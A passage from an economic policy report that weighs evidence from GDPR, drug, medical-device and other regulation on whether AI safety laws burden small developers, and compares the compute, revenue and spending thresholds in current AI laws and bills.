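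A fixed compliance cost does not easily explain this pattern. Some of the small vendors may have obeyed the law, but websites could not easily check and may have seen well-known vendors as safer. Visitors do not seem to have caused the change by refusing consent, because concentration rose by the same 25 points on sites with and without a consent management tool.

By the end of 2018 the overall concentration index was back within 1 per cent of its starting level, but advertising was still 6 per cent more concentrated. The researchers made only one scan before the deadline and had no unaffected websites for comparison, since the law also influenced foreign sites. They put most weight on the result after one week, because vendor use had been growing for years and that growth could hide a lasting effect. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until December 2020, so the rebound may also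 have occurred because websites relaxed their compliance when they saw no penalties.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps a quarter had been leaving the store, but 600,000 left in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. Around a third of all apps left within three quarters, though these accounted for about 3 per cent of total usage. The number of new apps entering the store then fell by 47.2 per cent.

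Janßen and colleagues worried more about the apps that never appeared. Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so higher costs also deter some that would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 per cent, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that the law prevented successes as well as failures. Using an economic model that included this effect, the researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps.

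"GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps" has no comparison group of apps that the EU's data protection law left unaffected. Of the apps made by EU developers, 42.1 per cent left the store within a year, but so did between 37.7 and 50 per cent of apps from six distant countries, including India and Japan. Either the law affected developers everywhere or something else was removing apps, and Konrad Kollnig and Reuben Binns argued for the second explanation in a response published by the University of Oxford (2022). In December 2017 Google announced that it would start removing outdated apps, which it had not done on this scale in the store's ten years. The total was already falling before the law took effect in May 2018, and more than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day in late March. Apple, which had always cleared out old apps, lost only about a tenth of its total after the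 law took effect, and it had been losing apps before.

Google's clean-up is a serious objection to the exit figures but a weaker one to the finding about new apps. The number of new apps on Apple's store also halved by late 2018, which the clean-up cannot explain. A maturing market might explain it, since the decline on both stores began in the second half of 2017, but developers who knew the law was coming would also have held back then. In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The law very probably deterred some small developers, but it could have reduced the number of new apps by much less than half.

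### Approval before sale

Drug approval is a closer precedent for AI licensing than the GDPR, because an American drug company has to convince officials before it sells a drug, while the GDPR lets a company launch without approval and face a fine later. In 1962 Congress amended the drug law to require proof of effectiveness as well as safety, and ended automatic approval for drugs that officials did not object to in time.

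Peltzman measured the effect in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). Using data from before the amendments, he estimated how the number of new drugs depended on the size of the market, and projected that relationship forward. It predicted about 40 new drugs a year, but companies introduced only about 16. He attributed the whole gap to the law. He also found little sign that the law had reduced the share of ineffective drugs, and estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on their medicines.

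Critics replied that a projection for one country cannot separate the law's effect from other changes in the early 1960s. Researchers might have used up the easiest discoveries. Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, would have made drug companies more cautious under any law. Peltzman also counted a minor variation on an old drug the same as a cure.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas partly separated the effect of American drug regulation from other causes of declining innovation in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). They compared the United States with Britain, which did not then require the same proof that a drug was effective. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell roughly sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. Much of the decline would therefore have happened without the American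 rules, but on these figures the rules still doubled the cost of finding a new drug.

Neither study separated small companies from large ones, but Thomas's *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990) did, covering the 1960s and early 1970s. Research productivity collapsed at the smaller American drug companies and hardly changed at the larger ones. The larger companies gained overall because they sold more with fewer new competitors. Among the approval studies, this is the most direct support for the barrier claim, though the large companies could have gained in this way even if they had opposed the law.

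Earlier research found that drug companies had some advantage in being first, but *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found the opposite for high-risk medical devices. In more than three decades of US records, the first device in a new category waited 7.2 months (34 per cent) longer for approval than the devices that followed it. The trade website Fierce Biotech reported Stern's estimate that this delay added $6.7 million to the average $94 million cost of bringing such a device to market.

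Stern found that the novelty of the technology explained little of the delay for first applicants. Approval became noticeably faster after officials published objective guidelines, which suggests that first applicants were waiting partly because nobody had settled what they had to prove. Small firms were less likely to be first into a category. This may be because they are least able to withstand the wait, but large firms might also be better at inventing new categories, and approval records contain little information about devices that small firms abandoned before applying.

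In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) compared types of medical device already on sale for which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had relaxed its requirements with similar types whose rules had not changed. He cites a survey that put the average cost of approval at $75 million for the strictest route and $24 million for the middle one. After 12 types moved from the strictest class to the middle one, the number of new firms entering rose by 600 per cent from an average of 0.1 a year, which is roughly one extra firm per type every 20 months. Patent filings and new devices more than doubled, with the largest gains among small firms that had little experience of regulation.

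Other devices moved from the middle class to the lightest, which generally requires a company only to register. New entrants increased by 72 per cent, prices for outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32 per cent, and serious injuries and deaths declined. Rogers thinks legal liability partly explains the improvement in safety. FDA clearance had given manufacturers a defence in court, and when they lost it they had more reason to prevent injuries. Large manufacturers improved most, perhaps because a small firm can escape a huge claim through bankruptcy. These findings support Erickson's preference for liability, although liability worked best on the largest firms. The FDA chose device types that it already considered relatively safe, so we can't infer from these results what would happen if it relaxed the rules for dangerous or unfamiliar ones.

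Approval can also help a newcomer, because buyers have more reason to trust a product that officials have checked. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2015) compared American device rules with the looser European ones. The extra American testing raises costs and delays entry, but usage patterns suggested that American buyers learned something valuable from it. An article published by the LSE counted 39 coronary stents, the tubes that hold arteries open, on sale in the EU and 11 in the United States. Europeans had more choice but knew less about how well each stent performed. The websites that kept Google after the GDPR similarly knew little about small vendors, and a trusted certificate might have made them less cautious.

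### Firms that stay small

Lawmakers often protect small firms by exempting them, as some AI laws do for companies below a revenue threshold. France has long placed extra duties on employers with 50 or more workers, such as setting up a works council and a safety committee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined French firms from 1995 to 2007. In 2000, about 400 French manufacturers had exactly 49 employees and about 160 had exactly 50.

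The duties cost larger employers the equivalent of an estimated 2.3 per cent tax on labour. The estimated total loss to the economy was 3.4 per cent of national income, or 1.3 per cent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, larger firms lost something and small firms gained, because they could hire people the larger firms would otherwise have employed. A rule that exempts small firms can therefore hurt the economy while shifting the advantage towards those firms, contrary to the barrier claim.

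The estimate of the national loss depends heavily on the model. Some of the clustering at 49 employees may also come from how firms report their size. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, in *Économie et Statistique*, found much less of it in social-security records than in the tax returns that firms fill in themselves. In 2019 the French government weakened the incentive to stop at 49 by requiring a firm to stay above the threshold for five years in a row before most of the duties apply.

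The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American accounting law passed in 2002 after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, gives some idea of what a compulsory outside audit costs. Section 404 requires public companies to assess their own financial controls and have an auditor check the assessment. Regulators first applied it to companies whose publicly traded shares were worth at least $75 million. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above that line with companies just below it, which should otherwise have been similar.

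Compliance roughly doubled the audit fees of the companies above the line. They reported profits more cautiously, a sign that the audits had improved the accounts, but on balance their market value fell. Iliev measured costs in the early years, when auditors were still learning the job. Regulators adopted a less demanding audit standard in 2007, so later costs were probably lower. His method also gives little information about companies far from the line, and share prices don't reflect any benefit to people who did not own the shares.

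Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies stayed below the $75 million line by investing less and paying out more cash to shareholders. Congress nevertheless made the exemption from the outside audit permanent for smaller companies in 2010. Lawmakers accepted some distortion near the line in order to spare every company well below it, and an AI revenue floor involves the same tradeoff.

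### Rules passed after a disaster

Sarbanes-Oxley responded to visible harm, and it still burdened small companies. People who would rather wait for evidence before regulating AI could say that accounting is a special case. Two older American laws, on medicines and on meat, provide further evidence on whether rules written after a disaster fit the problem better and favour large firms less.

The 1962 drug amendments were poorly suited to the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide did most of its damage abroad because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it under a 1938 safety law. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over its prices, and his bill was in trouble until the news about thalidomide revived it. Congress also tightened the safety rules, but the main new burden was proving that a drug worked, whereas thalidomide's problem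 was that it was dangerous. If Thomas is right, the amendments left the larger companies better off. Supporters of early AI laws can fairly cite this as a case in which a crisis led Congress to pass a bill written for another purpose.

Malone News (2026), an opinion newsletter, uses the meat inspection law of 1906 to argue against AI safety rules and to explain what it thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are doing. Congress passed the law within months after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* revolted the public with its account of Chicago's slaughterhouses. According to the newsletter, big packers such as Armour and Swift had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it reopened European markets to American meat. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay for the inspectors, but they persuaded Congress to have the Treasury keep paying. The newsletter follows the economist Patrick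 Newman in adding that the law extended federal requirements to the packers' smaller competitors.

Historians support parts of this account. Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that the largest packers favoured federal inspection to reassure foreign buyers and to bring smaller competitors under the same rules. But James Harvey Young's *Pure Food* (1989) describes how hard the packers fought Beveridge's bill. Their allies in the House tried to weaken it, and President Theodore Roosevelt released a damning report on the Chicago plants to overcome them. With sales falling, the packers needed a government stamp that customers would believe. They accepted stronger inspection, but avoided the fee and a requirement to print the date on cans. Because they opposed much of what Beveridge proposed, their support for inspection in general does not prove that they wrote the law.

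Small local butchers tried to use meat inspection laws to raise costs for the Chicago packers, the largest companies in the industry. Gary Libecap's *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust* (1992) explains that refrigerated beef from Chicago undercut the butchers in the 1880s. They and their allies claimed that it came from diseased cattle and campaigned for inspection laws. Minnesota, for example, required an inspector to see each animal alive, within the state, in the 24 hours before slaughter, which excluded all beef slaughtered in Chicago. The Supreme Court struck the law down in 1890.

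The claim that the 1906 law drove small packers out of business is harder to support. The law covered meat sold across state lines or abroad, so a packer that sold only within one state was exempt, and Congress did not require the states to match federal standards until 1967. The Treasury paid the inspectors, so small interstate packers owed no inspection fee, though they still had to pay for cleaner buildings. A few companies already dominated the dressed beef trade before 1906, so their later dominance is weak evidence about the law's effect. Kolko, Young and Libecap show a good deal about who wanted which rules, but they do not establish how many small packers closed because of this law.

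Large companies shaped the meat law and profited under the drug law, even though lawmakers waited for visible harm before passing both. These are only two cases, and nobody can observe how the same laws would have turned out if they had passed earlier. Visible harm did help the public's side in one way, because Roosevelt could send people into the Chicago plants to write down what they saw, and the packers could not easily dispute their account.

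### What carries over to AI developers

The GDPR studies apply most directly to an AI law that covers developers of every size and costs each a similar amount. Such a law would probably reduce the number of small developers, although the evidence is too weak to say by how much. The French study is a better guide to a transparency rule that covers only the largest developers. It suggests that firms well below the size threshold would gain slightly and that some firms near it would limit their growth to stay under it.

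A startup exempt from safety rules might still lose customers to larger companies that comply. A bank choosing between two AI models may prefer the larger supplier if only that supplier has a safety plan and an outside audit, just as websites kept Google when they cut other vendors. The startup could volunteer for the audit, but it would then pay the cost that lawmakers had spared it. A cheap public test open to any developer would help the startup more, because buyers could compare it directly with its larger competitors.

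Licensing has the worst record for small firms, at least where Thomas and Rogers measured it. Stern's results support the critics less than they first appear to, because the extra wait in her study fell on the pioneer, and at the frontier of AI the pioneer would usually be one of the large laboratories. Later developers would apply once officials knew what to ask for. Her finding about published guidelines suggests that a licensing agency should decide on its tests before it opens, which would be difficult for harms that nobody has yet observed.

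Rogers studied established devices, and he warns that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a product fails can encourage innovation but also raise the risk. People are still discovering how AI systems fail, so his work supports relaxing an AI licence as evidence of safety builds up more than it supports having no licence at the start.

The app study covers developers very different from frontier AI companies. Hundreds of thousands of new apps used to appear every quarter, many of them made on tiny budgets, whereas only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model. The halving of new apps therefore does not imply that a safety rule would halve the number of frontier laboratories. The comparison works better for firms that fine-tune open-weight models or build products on other companies' models. Their success is probably as hard to predict as that of apps, so a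 rule that discouraged half of these firms might prevent nearly half of the eventual successes.

Enforcement also affects the cost of a law. Johnson and colleagues found that websites cut their vendors sharply at the GDPR deadline and brought many back during months without fines. Websites with few EU users cut more than those with many, perhaps because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue. An AI law with similar fines could lead foreign startups to avoid a market where they earn little. Small developers that retreat in the first weeks of a new AI law may return once they see how officials apply it, and a law that has no effect in those weeks may still become expensive after the first large fine.

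## Which developers the laws and bills cover

The EU's privacy law applies to firms of every size, whereas most AI safety laws use a compute threshold, sometimes with a revenue floor, to exempt smaller developers. Whether these laws create a barrier for smaller developers therefore depends on where legislators set the thresholds, and on whether the thresholds still separate large developers from small ones a few years later.

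### Six legal texts

| Text | Compute threshold | Revenue floor | Fine-tuning | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | No separate rule | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government |
| EU AI Act, with its 2025 guidelines | 10^25 FLOP for the strictest duties, about 10^23 for basic ones | None | A firm takes on duties if it adds more than a third of the original model's computation | Above 10^25: test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model |
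| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in computing costs | None | Covered from 3 × 10^25 FLOP if it cost over $10 million | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, outside audits, reasonable care |
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the fullest duties | Later training counts towards the total | Safety plan, report on each new model, incident reports |
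| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million for the fullest duties | Similar to SB 53 | Safety plan, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, plus independent audits |

President Biden's order required only reporting, but its lower threshold for biological models covered small developers almost immediately. EvolutionaryScale, a startup founded by former Meta researchers, trained its protein model ESM3 with about 10^24 FLOP in 2024, ten times that threshold.

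The EU AI Act has no revenue floor, so a young company that trains a model above 10^25 FLOP must do the same testing and incident reporting as Google. The company can try to persuade the European Commission that its model does not pose the systemic risks the Act covers. The Commission can also impose these duties on models below that threshold. Its July 2025 guidelines add a much lower threshold, about 10^23 FLOP, above which developers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, such as documentation and a copyright policy.

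SB 1047 originally used computation alone to determine which models it covered. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, critics complained that the bill would cover ordinary models as computation became cheaper, and legislators added the $100 million cost test in response. Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill, saying in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

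SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP must publish a report when it releases the model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish a full safety plan, and only they face the law's civil penalties. New York's bill had no revenue floor when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, which would have included a startup with a lot of funding but little revenue. The final version uses the $500 million revenue floor instead.

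The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* treats the laws of California, New York and Illinois as one emerging framework. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft, closely followed that framework and applied a revenue threshold even to the lower tier of developers.

### How many developers are above each line

By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the computation used to train published models, had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP. The first was GPT-4, in 2023. About a dozen developers made these models, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, as well as the French startup Mistral, the chipmaker Nvidia and several Chinese companies. Epoch estimated that only a few models, including xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Most developers keep these figures secret, so an estimate near a threshold could easily fall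 on the wrong side of it.

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, forecasts how many models will exceed the fixed compute thresholds by the end of 2028. Its 90 per cent ranges are 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with more models added each year than the year before. A large laboratory releases several models a year, so there would be fewer developers than models. If each developer accounted for five models, about 20 to 60 developers would have models above 10^25 and 9 to 30 would have models above 10^26.

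A company-size test greatly reduces the number of developers covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with billions in revenue and spending. There are roughly five of these, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the EU, by contrast, the full duties apply to all of the dozen or so developers, including Mistral, that sell there and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP.

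### What a training run costs

The cost of a training run depends on how fast its chips run in practice and what they cost to rent. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform about 10^15 FLOP a second in the number format most developers then used for training. In practice a developer might get 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it would cost about $14 million.

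The Chinese developer DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model to test this estimate. It reported 2.788 million chip-hours, which it priced at $2 each, for a total of $5.6 million. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, that the model learns from. With DeepSeek's figures of 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At the same cost per operation, 10^25 FLOP would have cost $17 million.

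Newer chips do more work but cost more to rent. The second row below is based on a chip that performs 10^15 useful operations a second and rents for $4 an hour. The third row starts from the same figures and adds the assumption that a dollar buys 30 per cent more computing each year for five years, which is close to the long-run trend Epoch has measured for AI chips.

| Assumptions | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
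|---|---|---|---|
| H100-class chip at $2 an hour | $14 million | $139 million | $1.4 billion |
| Newer chip at $4 an hour | $11 million | $111 million | $1.1 billion |
| Newer chip after five years of cheaper computing | $3 million | $30 million | $300 million |

These prices cover one successful training run and leave out salaries, data and experiments, which can cost far more. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, and Epoch estimated that most of it went to experiments and other work rather than the final training of the models it released.

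Andrew Ng objected in 2023 that computing power gets cheaper, so small companies without the compliance staff of big technology firms would eventually cross the executive order's threshold. "Today's supercomputer is tomorrow's pocket watch," he wrote. On the table's assumptions, the 10^26 FLOP that cost more than $100 million at the start would cost $30 million five years later, which a well-funded startup could afford. Ng also expected the reporting duties to grow over time, as tax codes do.

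He is right about prices, but a model is no safer because it is cheaper to train. If 10^26 FLOP was enough to build something dangerous in 2025, it will still be enough in 2030, and better algorithms might make the later model more capable. Whether the rule is still useful then depends on how well the world has adapted. Software companies may have repaired the weaknesses that the first dangerous models could find, in which case a rule for later models of the same strength would burden small firms for little benefit. But if the danger is help with a biological weapon, the defences may not have improved nearly as much.

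Ng preferred to regulate the applications of AI instead of the models, but such rules can cover many more small firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that covered developers, distributors and business users of AI but exempted officially defined small businesses. Companies would have had to write risk plans and impact assessments for systems that materially affected access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The definition of these systems was so broad that an employer advertising a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm helps decide who sees the advertisement.

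### Reinforcement learning and distillation

Compute thresholds can also cover too few developers, as became clear with the first reasoning models. Legislators chose training computation because it was a reasonable guide to a model's ability. At the time, Ball and Ramakrishnan write, people assumed that about 99 per cent of that computation went into pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text.

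Developers now also rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes it more likely to repeat what succeeded. In September 2024, the month of Newsom's veto, OpenAI released o1, which used this method to learn to reason before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The small model beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and almost certainly fell outside SB 1047's definition. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that 10 to 20 per cent of total computation was used after pretraining, and many expected the share to grow.

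Reasoning models also do better on many tasks when they use more computation after release, so two companies could get quite different abilities from the same model. A threshold based on training computation does not count this later computation.

Even the total computation used in training is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include computation spent generating artificial training data, repeating part of a run that crashed, or trying a technique that proved useless. A model that keeps learning after release raises a larger problem, because counting all its later computation would eventually push almost any popular model over the threshold. SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning, and the EU guidelines count the computation used to generate artificial data in most cases. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one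 state but not in another. A company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the most convenient counting method, and officials would have to audit its training records to find out whether it had.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and the student gains some of the teacher's skill at a fraction of the cost. If a company trains an existing model with 30 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of a stronger model's answers, the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs roughly $2,500 at the H100 price. The student won't match its teacher in general, but it may come close at a narrow task, including a dangerous one.

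New York's original bill would have covered distilled models if the computing cost more than $5 million, but the student in this example cost far less. Counting the teacher's computation towards the student's total would cover the student, but it would also cover thousands of small firms that train harmless products on a larger model's answers.

### Companies that fine-tune someone else's model

Laws have to specify whether a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model above the threshold becomes the developer of a frontier model. The EU's guidelines treat a company as the new provider if it adds more than a third of the original model's training computation. For a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, a third would cost about $4 million to $5 million. A startup that spends $100,000 on fine-tuning with H100s adds less than 1 per cent of the original computation, far below the one-third cutoff.

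SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have cost about $40 million. Below that threshold, the original developer would have remained responsible for modified versions of its model. This would have protected startups, but it worried publishers of open-weight models.

SB 53 is less clear about companies that modify another developer's model. Its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". This could mean that a startup making a small change to another company's model trained with 10^26 operations must count the original training too, and so becomes a frontier developer, or that it counts only its own work. Even on the stricter reading, a startup earning less than $500 million would have to produce the shorter reports but not a full safety plan. Still,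 a small company could reasonably want the question answered before choosing an open model.

### Did Anthropic draw the line too low?

On 16 October 2026 Politico published the draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The next day Sacks asked on X whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post. In it, he accepted that some of the bill's ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies but predicted that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

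Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei published his principles for legislation. He put the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), which would make the proposed line of 10^25 FLOP 100 times too low. He said that a startup that fine-tunes an open-weight model of 10^25 FLOP "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime". The South Korean article *AI 속도조절론의 속내는 '인류 보호'가 아닌 경쟁자 제거?* (OhmyNews) quotes this remark, agrees with Sacks and argues that a line at 10^27 would be enough to regulate the frontier companies.

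Sacks is right that the gap is very large. By the prices above, a developer could cross Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 FLOP for $11 million to $14 million, while a leading model would cost more than $1 billion to train. But he leaves out the company-size test in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released in June. The framework covers a developer only if it trains models above 10^25 FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup below both amounts would have no duties under the framework, whatever model it fine-tuned.

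Whether the draft bill kept this second test, based on size, matters more than the exact threshold in the first. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that a company spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and thinks the draft is far too weak, also said it closely matches the framework. But Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft omits some things the company wants in law. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the size test to the framework and does not list it among the draft's provisions. None of these sources quotes the draft's definition of a covered developer. The draft probably kept the size test, given these accounts, but if it did not, Sacks was right about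 much of what he said.

Anthropic has not answered Sacks on the compute threshold as directly as it answered its critics on safety. Cimino's reply, reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, addressed four other criticisms: the override of state laws, the power to block a model, the amount of harm that triggers that power, and whether the draft had kept up with the summer's incidents. Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Amodei had earlier argued that Anthropic's proposals exempt smaller companies by revenue or spending, which does answer Sacks if the bill contains the exemption.

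Sacks has named two companies that allow a more concrete test. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that he said in a July podcast that Thinking Machines, the startup of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, and the coding-tool maker Cursor had both built on the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5. That model's published size and training data imply about 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, below even Anthropic's threshold.

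Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, said in March 2026 that the open model had supplied only about a quarter of the computation behind the company's Composer 2. That implies a total of about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold in Anthropic's framework. Cursor had also announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, so it would not qualify for the exemption. Anthropic's framework would therefore cover Cursor, but California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not. Thinking Machines would be exempt unless its AI revenue or research spending passed the limits.

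Cursor competes with Anthropic in coding tools, so Sacks has a fair point about companies of this kind. They use far less computation for training than frontier developers do, but they have become large businesses and can pay for a safety plan much more easily than the small startups he describes.

If the law exempts small companies, lowering the compute threshold from 10^27 to 10^25 operations mostly adds the smaller models of large developers and brings in large companies that train only mid-sized models. Covering the smaller models has a safety benefit because, as o1-mini showed, a small model can be unusually capable. The danger for startups is that Congress might keep Anthropic's low threshold but negotiate away the exemption that protects them from it.

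The FRONTIER Act would set different thresholds, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Any developer above 10^26 FLOP would have to provide transparency and incident reports. A "large" developer, with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months, would also need a published safety plan and an annual independent audit. The top tier would start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI development spending.

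Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's framework is consistently more lenient toward small companies. A startup that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, earns $80 million and has spent $1.2 billion over three years would be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act but exempt under Anthropic's framework. A company with a model of 3 × 10^25 FLOP and $600 million in AI revenue would be covered by Anthropic's framework but would not be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act. Legislators who want to avoid burdening venture-funded laboratories therefore have reason to prefer Anthropic's company test, while the FRONTIER Act's compute threshold is better for successful software firms.

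### Revenue floors, rising thresholds and spending tests

Amodei has cited the $500 million revenue floors in California and New York as a way to shield smaller laboratories. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, notes that startups dispute this, and advises legislators to look at what AI companies experience. The startups' complaint is plausible. A startup that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP still has the lower tier of duties in California, and if a large company buys a controlling stake in it, their combined revenue counts toward the floor. Customers may also demand safety documents that the law does not. Baker Botts advises businesses that build, buy or depend on advanced AI to discuss testing and incident reporting with their suppliers, because these are likely to shape future contracts. These costs should still be much smaller than the cost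 of full coverage, and a customer might demand the same documents without any law.

A floor based only on revenue would exempt Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the Great American AI Act for leaving out such laboratories. Anthropic's framework covers them by treating research spending as an alternative to revenue. The company proposed a similar pair of tests in 2025, with a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. Its 2026 version raised that cutoff fivefold, which exempts more companies.

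Legislators could instead let the compute threshold rise, as SB 1047's cost test would have done automatically. At the H100 price, $100 million bought about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so at first the 10^26 FLOP test would have determined which models the law covered. With the amount of computing a dollar buys growing 30 per cent a year, the cost test would have become the stricter one after little more than a year. After five years, the law would have applied only to models trained with at least about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

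Another method is to cover only models whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. In Kumar and Manning's median forecast, such a rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with little growth. That would answer Ng's objection. But the rule would stop covering a model once someone else trained a much larger one, even though the first was as dangerous as before. Officials would also need to know the size of the largest run, which companies often keep secret.

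Somebody must also have the power to change a fixed threshold. The European Commission can amend its own, and SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the legislature. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An agency that could change the threshold without legislative approval could keep up with the technology better, but it would also be a more attractive target for capture, since a company could gain by persuading officials to lower the threshold far enough to cover a rival.

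Anthropic's framework suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may eventually make more sense than one based on computation. It would address the danger more directly and could cover distilled models. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that it would also reward developers for not testing their models for dangerous abilities, since without tests they would have no evidence that the law applied. Officials could reduce this problem by running the tests themselves, but then they would have to test models from developers the law might not cover.

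Ball's idea of regulating frontier companies instead of their models requires a way to decide which companies count, and Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a spending test. Their sample clause covers any entity that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that officials can track a company's budget more easily than its training methods, and that the set of frontier companies changes more slowly than the models do. The switch to reinforcement learning would not have let any company escape this test, because a company pays for computation whichever method it uses.

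A spending test would leave out almost every startup for now, which makes it the best of these remedies for answering the claim that the rules create a barrier to entry. But the billion-dollar threshold would stay fixed while the industry grows quickly. Epoch's researchers estimated in 2024 that the cost of training frontier models had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. At that rate, a startup's spending would go from $100 million to $1 billion in under three years. Companies would also argue about which salaries and data centres count as research, although tax authorities already settle similar disputes over research credits.

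A $1 billion spending test would exempt a small developer even if its model were dangerous. The startup that built ESM3, a leading biological model, used about 1 per cent of the computation that Biden's executive order set as its threshold for general models, and the spending test would not cover the company. A legislature could add a separate, lower threshold for biological models, as Biden's order did, but that threshold would cover some small developers.

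## What compliance and licensing cost, and whether new developers still enter

A developer above the legal thresholds has to pay for safety plans, tests and sometimes audits, and a licensing scheme would also make it wait for approval. Few people have tried to estimate these costs. The most detailed study covers a different kind of AI, and the official analyses of state bills mostly estimate what the government would spend.

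### The EU's estimate for high-risk systems

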